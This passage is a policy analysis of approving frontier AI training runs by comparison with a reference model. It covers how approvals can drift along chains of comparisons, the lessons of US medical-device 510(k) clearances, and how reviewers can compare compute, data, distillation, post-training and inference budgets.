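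The AI Office has since worked on outside evaluation, the duty that the status removes. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, from October 2026, describes a workshop with experts from 19 organisations, where the Office proposed a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Stricter requirements could make outside evaluations more reliable but also harder to arrange, which would give companies more reason to claim the status. In July 2026 the Office also discussed with signatories how data on real-world use could support risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such data would help to show how much a model with a clean record has been used.

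Other guidance covers different parts of the code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the rules on who within a company is responsible for managing risk. Appendix 2 would benefit from similar guidance, especially on the terms "sufficient visibility" and "material increase", which careful companies could reasonably interpret differently.

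The Commission can now examine such judgements. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The European Commission promises in its *General FAQ* that, for companies that follow the code, enforcement will focus on whether they adhere to it.

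The public may find it hard to tell whether a company has relied on Appendix 2, because the justification goes to the AI Office in the Model Report and the status removes the duty to publish a summary of that report. Other companies that want to use the model as a reference also have less information about it. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind companies' safety claims, which would make those choices visible without dictating them. The choice of reference model would be a good one to include.

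## What happens when each approval rests on an earlier one

Once a developer has trained and released an approved model, that model can become the reference for the next application. If reviewers compare each model with the last one approved and allow small increases, the accepted level of capability or risk grows without anyone having to approve the total increase. This growth is called drift.

### How small steps add up

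Suppose a reviewer lets each new model exceed its reference by up to 3 percent on some measure of capability, and each approved model then serves as the next reference. If the first reference scores $C_0$, the highest score the reviewer could accept after $n$ approvals is

$$C_n = C_0 \times 1.03^n.$$

Ten approvals allow the score to rise by about 34 percent ($1.03^{10} \approx 1.34$), and twenty-four allow it to double. If the reviewer instead compares every model with the first one, the limit stays at 3 percent, however many models she approves.

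A 34 percent rise in a score can mean a much larger rise in danger. Suppose a cyberattack has ten stages, and a model gets each stage right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole attack 2.8 percent of the time. Raising the success rate per stage by 3 percent, to 72.1 percent, increases that to 3.8 percent, a change that a reviewer might call minor. After ten such increases, the success rate per stage has risen 34 percent, to about 94 percent, and the model completes the attack 54 percent of the time.

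Capabilities can drift upward across a chain of approvals even when the rules permit no increase, because tests miss small differences. If the tests cannot detect a difference smaller than 3 percent, a model that is 2 percent better will pass as equal. California's unlimited chain of exempt models could have drifted in this way, while the EU code explicitly permits minor increases.

The chain grows faster with more developers. One developer that gets two approvals a year needs five years to take ten steps. Five such developers need one year, if each can cite the newest approved model from any of them. A developer can also split a large increase into small ones. A reviewer would refuse one application for a 34 percent increase but accept ten for 3 percent each, so a limit on each step mainly affects how many applications the developer has to file.

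GovAI calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. It was writing about companies that lower their safeguards to match a rival's, but the reasoning also applies to capability. Each company may reasonably judge that it adds little to total risk, yet the total can become substantial without anyone noticing, especially if no regulator is tracking it. GovAI adds that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep" from companies' use of marginal risk.

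If the world's defences improve as models do, a more capable model may be no more dangerous than its ancestor was. But someone should have to argue for that at the new level of capability, and a chain of small comparisons never requires it. Comparison also need not let the accepted risk drift upwards. GovAI cites a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Drift is harder under that rule because the applicant has to match the best existing system, rather than any system a regulator once approved.

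### How the United States approves medical devices by comparison

The best-documented chain of comparative approvals is in American medical device regulation. Since 1976, manufacturers have often been able to sell a new device through a route called 510(k), by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, known as the predicate. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the two devices must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences do not raise different questions of safety. The alternative is premarket approval, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses whether the device itself is reasonably safe and effective.

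The 1976 law called for comparisons with devices already on sale that year, which would have been a fixed set of references. But the FDA also let manufacturers cite devices it had cleared by comparison, a practice known as piggybacking, and in 1990 Congress wrote this into law. Clearance by comparison became the normal way to get a reviewed device onto the market. In fiscal year 2013, according to the device lawyer Shapiro, the FDA issued 2,895 clearances and 44 premarket approvals.

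The chains can be long even when each application looks simple. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* covers 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165 ancestors.

### What the evidence shows

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, whether the route protected patients well. After studying the law, the FDA's practice and the available data on devices in use, the Institute's committee concluded that the route could not become a test of safety as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device. Nobody had systematically assessed the safety of the individual devices on sale in 1976, where the chains begin, so premise 1 of the comparative argument (that the reference's risk is known and acceptable)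 had never been established.

The committee also found that the FDA's data systems were too poor to trace a device's chain of predicates. The Institute of Medicine reports that, by the FDA's estimate, 29 percent of cleared devices had never gone on sale or were no longer available, but manufacturers could cite them as predicates. It also reports that in fiscal years 2005 to 2007, the FDA found about 99.5 percent of devices with new technology substantially equivalent to their predicates.

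Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, used FDA documents to trace the ancestry of DePuy's ASR XL hip implant through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. The FDA had cleared the implant in July 2008 without a clinical study. Congress had always meant devices in the highest risk class, which included metal-on-metal hips, to go through premarket approval, but a temporary exception from 1976 was still in force. In 2010 a registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 percent of patients with the implant needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

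The chain began with three hips from before 1976. Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). The ASR XL also combined three features that earlier devices had used only separately, which Ardaugh and colleagues called a "split predicate". The EU code could permit something similar because it allows a different reference model for each risk. A model that matches one predecessor in biology and another in hacking might be more dangerous than either, if an attack needs both skills.

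*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia and colleagues, 2023) covers all 156 devices cleared through the route that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, from 2017 to 2021. Of the 127 with identifiable predicates, 56 (44.1 percent) relied on a predicate that had itself had a Class I recall. Manufacturers had used 104 of the recalled devices as predicates for 265 newer ones, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. Devices with a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a Class I recall later (95 percent confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

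This is strong evidence that a predicate's record helps predict what happens to its descendants, but weaker evidence that the comparison caused the failures. Some kinds of device are more dangerous than others, and matching may not remove all of that difference. A count of Class I recalls also misses some serious failures. For example, the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM (UNI FEMORAL)* (2011) puts the hip implant's recall in Class II, the middle category.

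In a larger study, Pinar Karaca-Mandic and colleagues at the University of Minnesota analysed more than 35,000 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. Devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls were about 81 percent more likely to be recalled than devices that cited none. The increase is much smaller than in Kadakia's study, but the two studies measured different things, and both linked recalled predicates to a higher risk of recall.

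A chain can also transform a technology without any obvious failure. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) maps the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a robot that surgeons control to operate through small incisions. The 50 unique devices in that ancestry fell under 15 FDA product codes, including those for operating tables and surgical gauze. The robot's designers had combined features of many well-understood devices into something quite new, though the FDA had accepted every step as equivalent to earlier devices.

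### The case for the route

The route is generally faster and cheaper than premarket approval, for both manufacturers and the FDA. The FDA receives thousands of applications a year, so fully reviewing every device would take far more staff and make patients wait longer for minor improvements. The Institute of Medicine's committee did not believe unsafe devices were causing a public-health crisis, and thought that years of continued use gave at least some confidence in the older devices. Lefkovich and Rothenberg think laboratory testing controls small-scale creep in most cases.

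Most cleared devices are never recalled. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, followed 3,194 devices cleared from 2008 to 2023 and found that 6.2 percent were recalled, and 0.3 percent had Class I recalls. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, reviewed 28,556 devices and found that 97 percent of those recalled had come through the comparative route. But devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall, and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall, of devices cleared by comparison. The comparative route's large share of recalls therefore mostly reflects how many devices use it. This does not show that comparison is the safer method, because premarket approval is for the most dangerous devices.

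These figures are less reassuring for AI. A serious failure rate of 0.3 percent may be tolerable when each failure harms the patients with one particular device. At that rate, a reviewer who cleared 300 AI models should expect about one serious failure, which could be a model that helps someone cause mass casualties.

### Attempts at reform

The Institute of Medicine's committee wanted Congress to replace the route once the FDA had gathered enough information to design something better, but Congress has not done so. The law still disqualifies a predicate only if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it misbranded or adulterated, so a device its manufacturer recalled voluntarily normally remains eligible. Joseph Ross of Yale told Medical Xpress (2023) that closing this loophole would take an act of Congress. Redberg wants randomised trials for high-risk devices, according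 to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013).

In 2018 the FDA considered publicising devices that relied on old predicates, starting with those more than ten years old. It changed its approach after public comments. The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) explains that an old implant may have a long record of safe use, whereas for software a recent device may have better security. The agency instead recommended choosing a predicate that

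- the FDA cleared using well-established methods
- meets or exceeds expected safety and performance
- has no unresolved safety problems in its design or use
- has had no design-related recall.

These are recommendations, not rules, and the document was still a draft in 2026, according to MedDeviceGuide's *FDA 510(k) Predicate Best Practices*.

### How AI differs

The most important difference is that a device already exists when its manufacturer makes the comparison, so the FDA can ask for laboratory tests and, where necessary, clinical data. It often accepts less. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite a study of robotic surgery systems in which only 7.3 percent of clearances included clinical data and 27.9 percent included no supporting data. A reviewer of a planned model, by contrast, has only a forecast, so each link in a chain can add a forecasting error as well as a measurement error. If Alder,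 the company in the earlier examples, compares its planned model with one that Birch has not finished training, a reviewer may be unable to measure either model. The reviewer can prevent this by accepting only reference models that have been tested since their training ended.

Feedback is also likely to be worse for AI models than for medical devices. Repeat hip surgery is common enough, and recorded well enough, that an Australian registry reported a high rate for the ASR XL only two months after the FDA cleared it. A model that makes a rare catastrophe more likely could serve as a reference for years before anyone discovered the problem. AI developers also release new models quickly, and a company that releases two a year would match the seven generations of the typical surgical mesh in three and a half years.

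### Rules a reviewer could adopt

The simplest way to stop this drift is to require every applicant to compare its model with a fixed reference model that has passed a full assessment. A model approved only by comparison can never become a reference, so the capability limit rises only when a more capable model passes a full assessment. The drawback is that comparison becomes less useful to applicants as the reference model falls further behind the frontier.

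A fixed reference has to stay the same in practice. The Institute of Medicine describes device "creep", in which a manufacturer makes a series of minor changes without a new application until the device on sale differs significantly from the one the FDA cleared. AI developers can similarly change a released model through further post-training and keep its name. The reviewer should therefore require the developer to preserve the exact version she assessed, with its safeguards and tools, so that people can run new tests on it later.

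A reviewer who allows chains could cap the total increase since the last full assessment. If the cap is 5 percent and a model is 3 percent above the last fully assessed model, its successor can improve on it by only about 1.9 percent. Once the cap is reached, any further increase requires another full assessment. The cap should apply regardless of who trained the models in between. Otherwise, a developer that had used up its allowance could cite a rival's newer model and start again.

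The reviewer should check the cap by testing the new model directly against the original rather than by adding up the reported increases. If each comparison has a standard error of 2 points, the sum of ten independent comparisons has a standard error of about 6 points ($2\sqrt{10} \approx 6.3$), compared with 2 for a single direct comparison.

An expiry date would limit how long anyone could rely on an old assessment. AI assessments need one because testers and attackers keep finding new ways to draw capabilities out of the same model, so an assessment can become too optimistic even if the model never changes. The evidence from devices does not support simply preferring newer references, since Karaca-Mandic and colleagues found that devices citing newer predicates were more likely to be recalled. When the assessment expires, the reviewer should have the reference tested again and keep it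 if it passes. The expiry period should run from the last full assessment. If it restarted with each approval, a chain of approvals could continue indefinitely without a new assessment.

Finally, the reviewer needs a public register that links every approved model to its reference, including the kind of indirect links that the FDA could not trace. When a reference fails, she could immediately stop new applications from citing it and then review all its descendants, not just the models that cited it directly. The urgency of each review would depend on the cause. If the original tests missed a dangerous capability, every descendant that relied on those tests is suspect. If attackers defeated one safeguard, she should first review the models that share it.

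A developer's decision to withdraw a reference model should also trigger a review, whatever reason the developer gives. When DePuy withdrew the ASR XL in Australia in 2009, a year before the worldwide recall, it cited "declining demand".

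## Comparing compute, data and training method

Once a reviewer has accepted a reference model, the applicant must show that the planned run stays within that model's compute, data and training method. A low compute total alone is little reassurance. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Those models would have stayed below the $10^{26}$ FLOP thresholds in SB 1047 and *Certified Safe*.

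### Raw compute and effective compute

The applicant should first add up the compute for all of training, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as well as pre-training. If the developer starts from an existing base model, the total should also include the compute used to train that model. Otherwise Alder, the hypothetical company in the earlier examples, could download a model that someone else trained with $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, spend $10^{24}$ FLOP on improving it, and declare only the second figure.

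Even a complete total can mislead if the two models come from different years, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Effective compute corrects for this:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{training compute} \times \text{efficiency gain since a chosen date}.$$

A comparative argument would naturally use the date when the developer trained the reference model. An efficiency gain of 5 means that the new method reaches the same performance as the old one with a fifth of the operations.

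Suppose Alder trained its reference model with $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and, 18 months later, plans a run of $4 \times 10^{25}$. On raw compute, the new run is 20 percent smaller. But if efficiency triples every year, the gain over 18 months is $3^{1.5} \approx 5.2$, and the ratio of effective compute is

$$\frac{4 \times 10^{25} \times 5.2}{5 \times 10^{25}} \approx 4.2.$$

The smaller run therefore has about 4.2 times the reference model's effective compute, slightly more than the fourfold increase that has triggered new tests under Anthropic's safety framework. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress.

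| Efficiency growth per year | Gain over 18 months | Effective compute relative to the reference | Largest run that stays within (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.8 | 2.3 | $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 3 times | 5.2 | 4.2 | $9.6 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 3.5 times | 6.5 | 5.2 | $7.6 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 10 times | 32 | 25 | $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ |

At threefold growth, Alder would have to cut its run to less than a fifth of the reference model's compute. The 20 percent cut it plans offsets only about eleven weeks of progress.

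These figures assume that Alder adopts everything the field has learned in 18 months. If it reuses its old method and data unchanged, the efficiency gain is 1 and the new run has 0.8 times the reference's effective compute. A reviewer who doesn't know what the applicant has changed can therefore use an industry-wide rate as a default, and the applicant can try to replace it with a better estimate.

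### How fast efficiency grows

The threefold rate is close to an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, they analysed the results of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Their 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

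*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a rate of about 3.5 times a year, using finished models from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. It measures each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model completes such tasks half the time. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rises with training compute in roughly a straight line, with the same slope in both families. The estimate combines this result with a theoretical model of progress, so its accuracy depends on that theoretical model.

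*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) implies a lower figure. Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two effects were mostly independent. If they multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

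At the other extreme, Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains.

These estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, while the time-horizon estimate concerns whole tasks. Patel and Han used ten fairly easy benchmarks, left out post-training, and worked at a scale four million times smaller than Alder's planned run. They also used public methods, and the leading companies presumably have better, secret ones. A reviewer who had to pick one number might reasonably start with 3 and then check how the result changes with 10.

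In November 2026 OpenAI released data that suggested a sudden acceleration. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed comparing developers by pre-training loss, also known as log-perplexity, and published OpenAI's own figures. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how this loss is calculated. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (a word or part of a word), averaged over a text. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 0.90 means that the geometric mean of those probabilities is about 41 percent.

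METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes these data for 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

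This sevenfold figure doesn't belong in the formula for effective compute, because it compares two rates of decline in loss, and loss can fall because a developer used more compute or used it more efficiently. OpenAI plotted its losses against time. Raschka would have liked a plot against training FLOP, which would have helped to separate the two causes.

The acceleration may also have an ordinary explanation. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the default hypothesis should be that OpenAI failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The timing fits, since an OpenAI executive described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pre-training had barely improved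 on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly, which gw's explanation would not cover.

Whatever the cause, progress at a single company can be much less steady than the industry average. A reviewer who assumed a constant rate of progress for OpenAI's pre-training would probably have been too strict before 2026 and too lenient afterwards. The blogger nostalgebraist finds a similar pattern in overall capability in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, perhaps because they began large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. If so, an applicant about to make the same change should expect a bigger jump than its past trend predicts.

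### Measuring the applicant's own gain

An applicant with good records can measure its own efficiency gain. Davidson describes an approach he considers natural for a company. Suppose it trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2026. The company uses its 2025 scaling curve, which relates compute to performance for the older training method, to calculate how much compute that method would have needed to match the new model. If the answer is $10^{26}$ FLOP, the gain is $10^{26} / (3 \times 10^{25})$, or about 3.

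An applicant can't do this before training because the new model has no performance to measure. It can only train small models with the old and new methods, compare them, and extrapolate. The extrapolated gain can be far too low if an improvement works better at larger scales. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. It might improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 at $10^{20}$ FLOP but by a factor of 4 at $10^{25}$. If Alder tested at the small scale, it would calculate an effective compute of $4.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and conclude that it was within the reference's $5 \times 10^{25}$. At full scale, the true figure would be at least $1.6 \times 10^{26}$, more than three times the reference.

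Small-scale tests can also overstate a gain. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have enough spare capacity to learn from good text even when it is mixed with a lot of poor text. Alder should therefore test at several scales, check whether the gain grows or shrinks, and extrapolate to the planned run. The safety margin should increase with the difference in scale between the largest test and the planned run.

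For pre-training, Alder could instead forecast the new base model's loss on the same text it used to test the reference, without calculating effective compute. The advantage is that loss combines the effects of compute, data quality and model design in one number. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training.

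Loss forecasts work best within one company. Mowshowitz points out that scores vary with the training data and with how a model divides text into tokens, which makes it hard to compare companies. Developers can also shift the number by choosing a different training setup or test format, as Kaplan warned in remarks reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. A reviewer should therefore treat a low forecast loss as a warning, but be more sceptical of a high one offered as reassurance.

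### Why the amount of data says little

An applicant's promise to train on no more data than the reference model used adds little to a promise about compute. For a standard model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Alder's $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP could train a model with 400 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, or one with half as many parameters on twice as many tokens. Once the reviewer knows the compute, she learns little from the number of tokens beyond the model's size.

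The quality of the data matters more than the quantity. In 2019, the standard public dataset in Patel and Han's experiments contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer datasets are much larger and better filtered, for example by a second model trained to predict which documents will improve performance. A company can apply a new filter to its old data and train a stronger model on fewer tokens.

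Averages can also hide the effect of specialised data. Suppose Alder adds 15 billion tokens of virology papers and laboratory protocols, or 0.1 percent of the total, to a dataset of 15 trillion. Even if the new material cut the model's loss on virology by a fifth, the average loss over a representative sample would fall by only about 0.02 percent. But the model could become much more useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon, while its general capability stayed the same.

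O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the reverse effect in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered out text related to biological threats, a small part of the training data, and got models that knew much less about the subject, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. Presumably, adding a small amount of data can likewise raise one capability without changing the others.

The tasks a developer uses for reinforcement learning may also affect which capabilities improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures of capability around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Progress did not speed up on a fourth measure, based on a test that allows only five attempts at writing working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on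 that kind of setting. If that explains the difference, a few thousand hacking exercises could improve a model's hacking ability more than a trillion tokens of ordinary web text.

The applicant should therefore break the comparison down by kind of severe risk, listing for each the relevant text and training tasks, their sources, and what is new since the reference model. Without this breakdown, a reviewer can learn little from a claim of "similar data".

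### Distillation and the teacher's compute

A compute total also leaves out what a model gains from training on a stronger model's outputs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared using its reasoning model R1. One of them, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, then solved 72.6 percent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model with large-scale reinforcement learning, the method that had made R1 strong, the model solved 47.0 percent.

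The fine-tuning also took little compute, about $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP if the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice. By the same rough formula, pre-training the teacher's base model had taken about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, more than 2,000 times as much. A student model fine-tuned this way gets some of the benefit of the teacher's pre-training without repeating it.

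It makes more sense to require a reference model at least as capable as the teacher in every relevant area than to add the teacher's compute to the student's total. Adding the compute would overcount, because a small student can't acquire all of a large teacher's capabilities. A developer who used a few hundred examples from a huge model would also have to declare all the compute used to train that model.

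That requirement applies only to distillation. A developer can distil first and then use reinforcement learning to train the student to outperform its teacher. DeepSeek's result with the Qwen model suggests that distillation would give reinforcement learning a much better starting point.

The teacher may also be an unreleased model. A company with a strong internal model can use it to write or grade training data for a weaker model it plans to release. If the reference is the best model on the market, the internal teacher may be much more capable, so the applicant should declare unreleased teachers too.

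Some distillation happens by accident. Web pages contain a growing amount of text written by AI models, so a dataset collected 18 months after the reference model's dataset will include the outputs of newer, stronger models. An applicant can estimate the amount of this text but probably can't remove it all. The reviewer should be more concerned about deliberate collection of model outputs, especially worked solutions in dangerous subjects.

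### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and changes in method

The clearest example of a model improving beyond what its pre-training compute and data would suggest is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released with R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to V3, a base model it had already trained, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The model attempted problems whose answers a computer could check, and the training rewarded it for correct answers and for laying out its reasoning in the required format. Its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

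If DeepSeek had used V3 as the reference model for R1-Zero, a comparison limited to pre-training would have shown no change, because the two models had the same architecture and pre-training data. According to figures DeepSeek published later, the reinforcement learning took about 101,000 chip-hours, while training V3 had taken about 2.8 million. Many reviewers would have treated this increase of less than 4 percent as negligible.

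The AIME tests mathematics, so a large gain on it does not prove that R1-Zero was more dangerous than V3. The method also works best where a computer can check the answer, so it would probably help less with tasks like planning a long laboratory project. But some dangerous skills are easy to check, such as writing a program that breaks into a test computer, because the program either works or doesn't.

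The pattern has held for larger models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A model with a lower loss can even score lower. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, clearly better than o3's 0.902, but scored only 137. These scores come from Anthropic's internal index and from tests run under different conditions, so small differences between models may not mean much, though the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is harder to dismiss.

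Raw compute has also been a poor guide to capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. An applicant who compared only the two models' pre-training compute would have wrongly predicted that GPT-5 would be weaker.

Ivanov estimated how much capability developers gain each year without improving the base model. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half as fast as the open-weight frontier. Over the 18 months in Alder's example, that would be about 10 points, or roughly nine months of progress at that frontier. Ivanov is unsure whether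 the result applies to closed models. If it does, a developer that exactly matches the reference model's pre-training should still expect a more capable model, unless it also keeps the old post-training.

Alder could support a claim that its training method is the same by committing to the same kind of reinforcement learning, on the same types of task, with no more compute. It should list any change, even one that requires little compute. The EU code's condition on known differences would cover a change like the one that produced R1-Zero, but only if the company could foresee that it would matter. DeepSeek had good reason to expect an improvement, though it could hardly have known before training that the score would rise by 55 points.

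### Computation spent in use

DeepSeek then raised R1-Zero's score from 71.0 to 86.7 percent without further training by having the model answer each question 64 times and taking the most common answer. This used 64 times as much computation per question. Longer reasoning also raises scores by using more computation. R1-Zero had learned during reinforcement learning to write much longer answers, so some of its earlier gain also came from this extra computation.

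Alder should therefore declare how much computation the planned model will be able to use on a task. This includes the maximum length of its reasoning, how many attempts it can make in parallel, which tools it has, and how many copies can work together. If Alder plans to let the new model reason for ten times as long as the reference model, the two systems differ even if the trained models turn out identical.

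Comparing two models at a single budget can miss differences in how well they use a larger one. Techkoll reports that METR researchers hypothesized in December 2026 that models differ in how efficiently they use additional output, and that this might explain why OpenAI's loss data show a sharp acceleration while measures of capability do not. If they are right, two models could each solve 40 percent of a set of problems when limited to 1,000 tokens, but 50 and 70 percent when allowed 100,000. Before training, Alder can at least run the reference at several budgets and use small models to estimate whether its new method makes longer reasoning more productive.

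Alder must also be able to enforce the budget. On its own service, it can cap the length of answers and limit the number of attempts. If it publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can ignore those limits. Alder's researchers may also give the model far larger budgets than customers get. The declaration should cover the largest budget that anyone is likely to use, and the reviewer should check whether testers studied the reference model with that much computation. A model that looked safe with short answers in 2025 may have untested abilities at the budgets common 18 months later.

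### What the applicant should disclose

| Input | What to disclose | What would support "within" | What should end the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The total for all stages, including any existing base model | Effective compute below the reference's, with a safety margin | Spending above the declared total |
| Efficiency | Changes in model design, and tests of old and new methods at several scales | A gain that is stable or predictable as scale increases | A gain too uncertain to project to full size |
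| Data | Sources, filtering, and the amount of text in each risk area | The same sources and filters, with nothing new in dangerous subjects | New specialised data in a risk area |
| Teachers | Every model that writes or grades training data | A reference at least as capable as each teacher | A stronger teacher, released or not |
| Post-training | Methods, types of task and compute | The same methods and tasks, with no more compute | A new form of reinforcement learning, or new tasks in a risk area |
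| Computation in use | Limits on reasoning, attempts, tools and copies | The same limits, and similar gains from extra computation | Higher limits, or open weights when the reference is closed |

The last column should apply throughout the run. If Alder's engineers find a better reinforcement learning method halfway through training, they should go back to the reviewer before using it, because the approval covers only the original plan.

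### What a reviewer can check without trade secrets

Compute is the easiest input to check without seeing the training code. Suppose Alder's invoices show that it has reserved 16,000 chips for 90 days, and that each can perform at most $10^{15}$ operations a second. Together, they could perform at most about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations in that time. Large training runs use only part of this capacity. At 40 percent, the total would be about $5 \times 10^{25}$, while Alder's declared $4 \times 10^{25}$ implies 32 percent. The reviewer should ask about the difference, and about any chips that Alder rents elsewhere. Electricity records would provide a second check.

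The reviewer could watch Alder train small models with the old and new methods and record only the compute and the test scores. She would then know how much more efficient the new method is without learning how it works. She could also keep a private set of recent text and have Alder report each base model's loss on it. Alder could not easily tune the models to this text because it would not know the text in advance.

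Data is harder to check, because a company's choice of data may be one of its most valuable secrets. An auditor working on Alder's premises could search the data for material on pathogens or software attacks and report only the amounts. Alder could also give the reviewer a cryptographic fingerprint of each data file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The auditor could later use the fingerprints to confirm that Alder had trained on the files it declared. She could also examine records of access to other companies' models to check for teacher models. None of these checks would reliably detect material that Alder had hidden, such as text in an undeclared file or model outputs bought through a third party.

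Some questions, particularly whether a new training method is important, require access to the secrets themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how an outside reviewer can be given that access. METR's researchers examined internal evidence, and Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

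A reviewer of training runs could publish her verdict in the same way and describe what she had seen, but outsiders would have to trust her on the most important points. Even full access might not settle the matter. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to read it.

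## Checking the finished model against the reference

Once a training run starts, the developer can test the model itself, so the comparison no longer has to rest on a forecast.

### Testing the forecast during training

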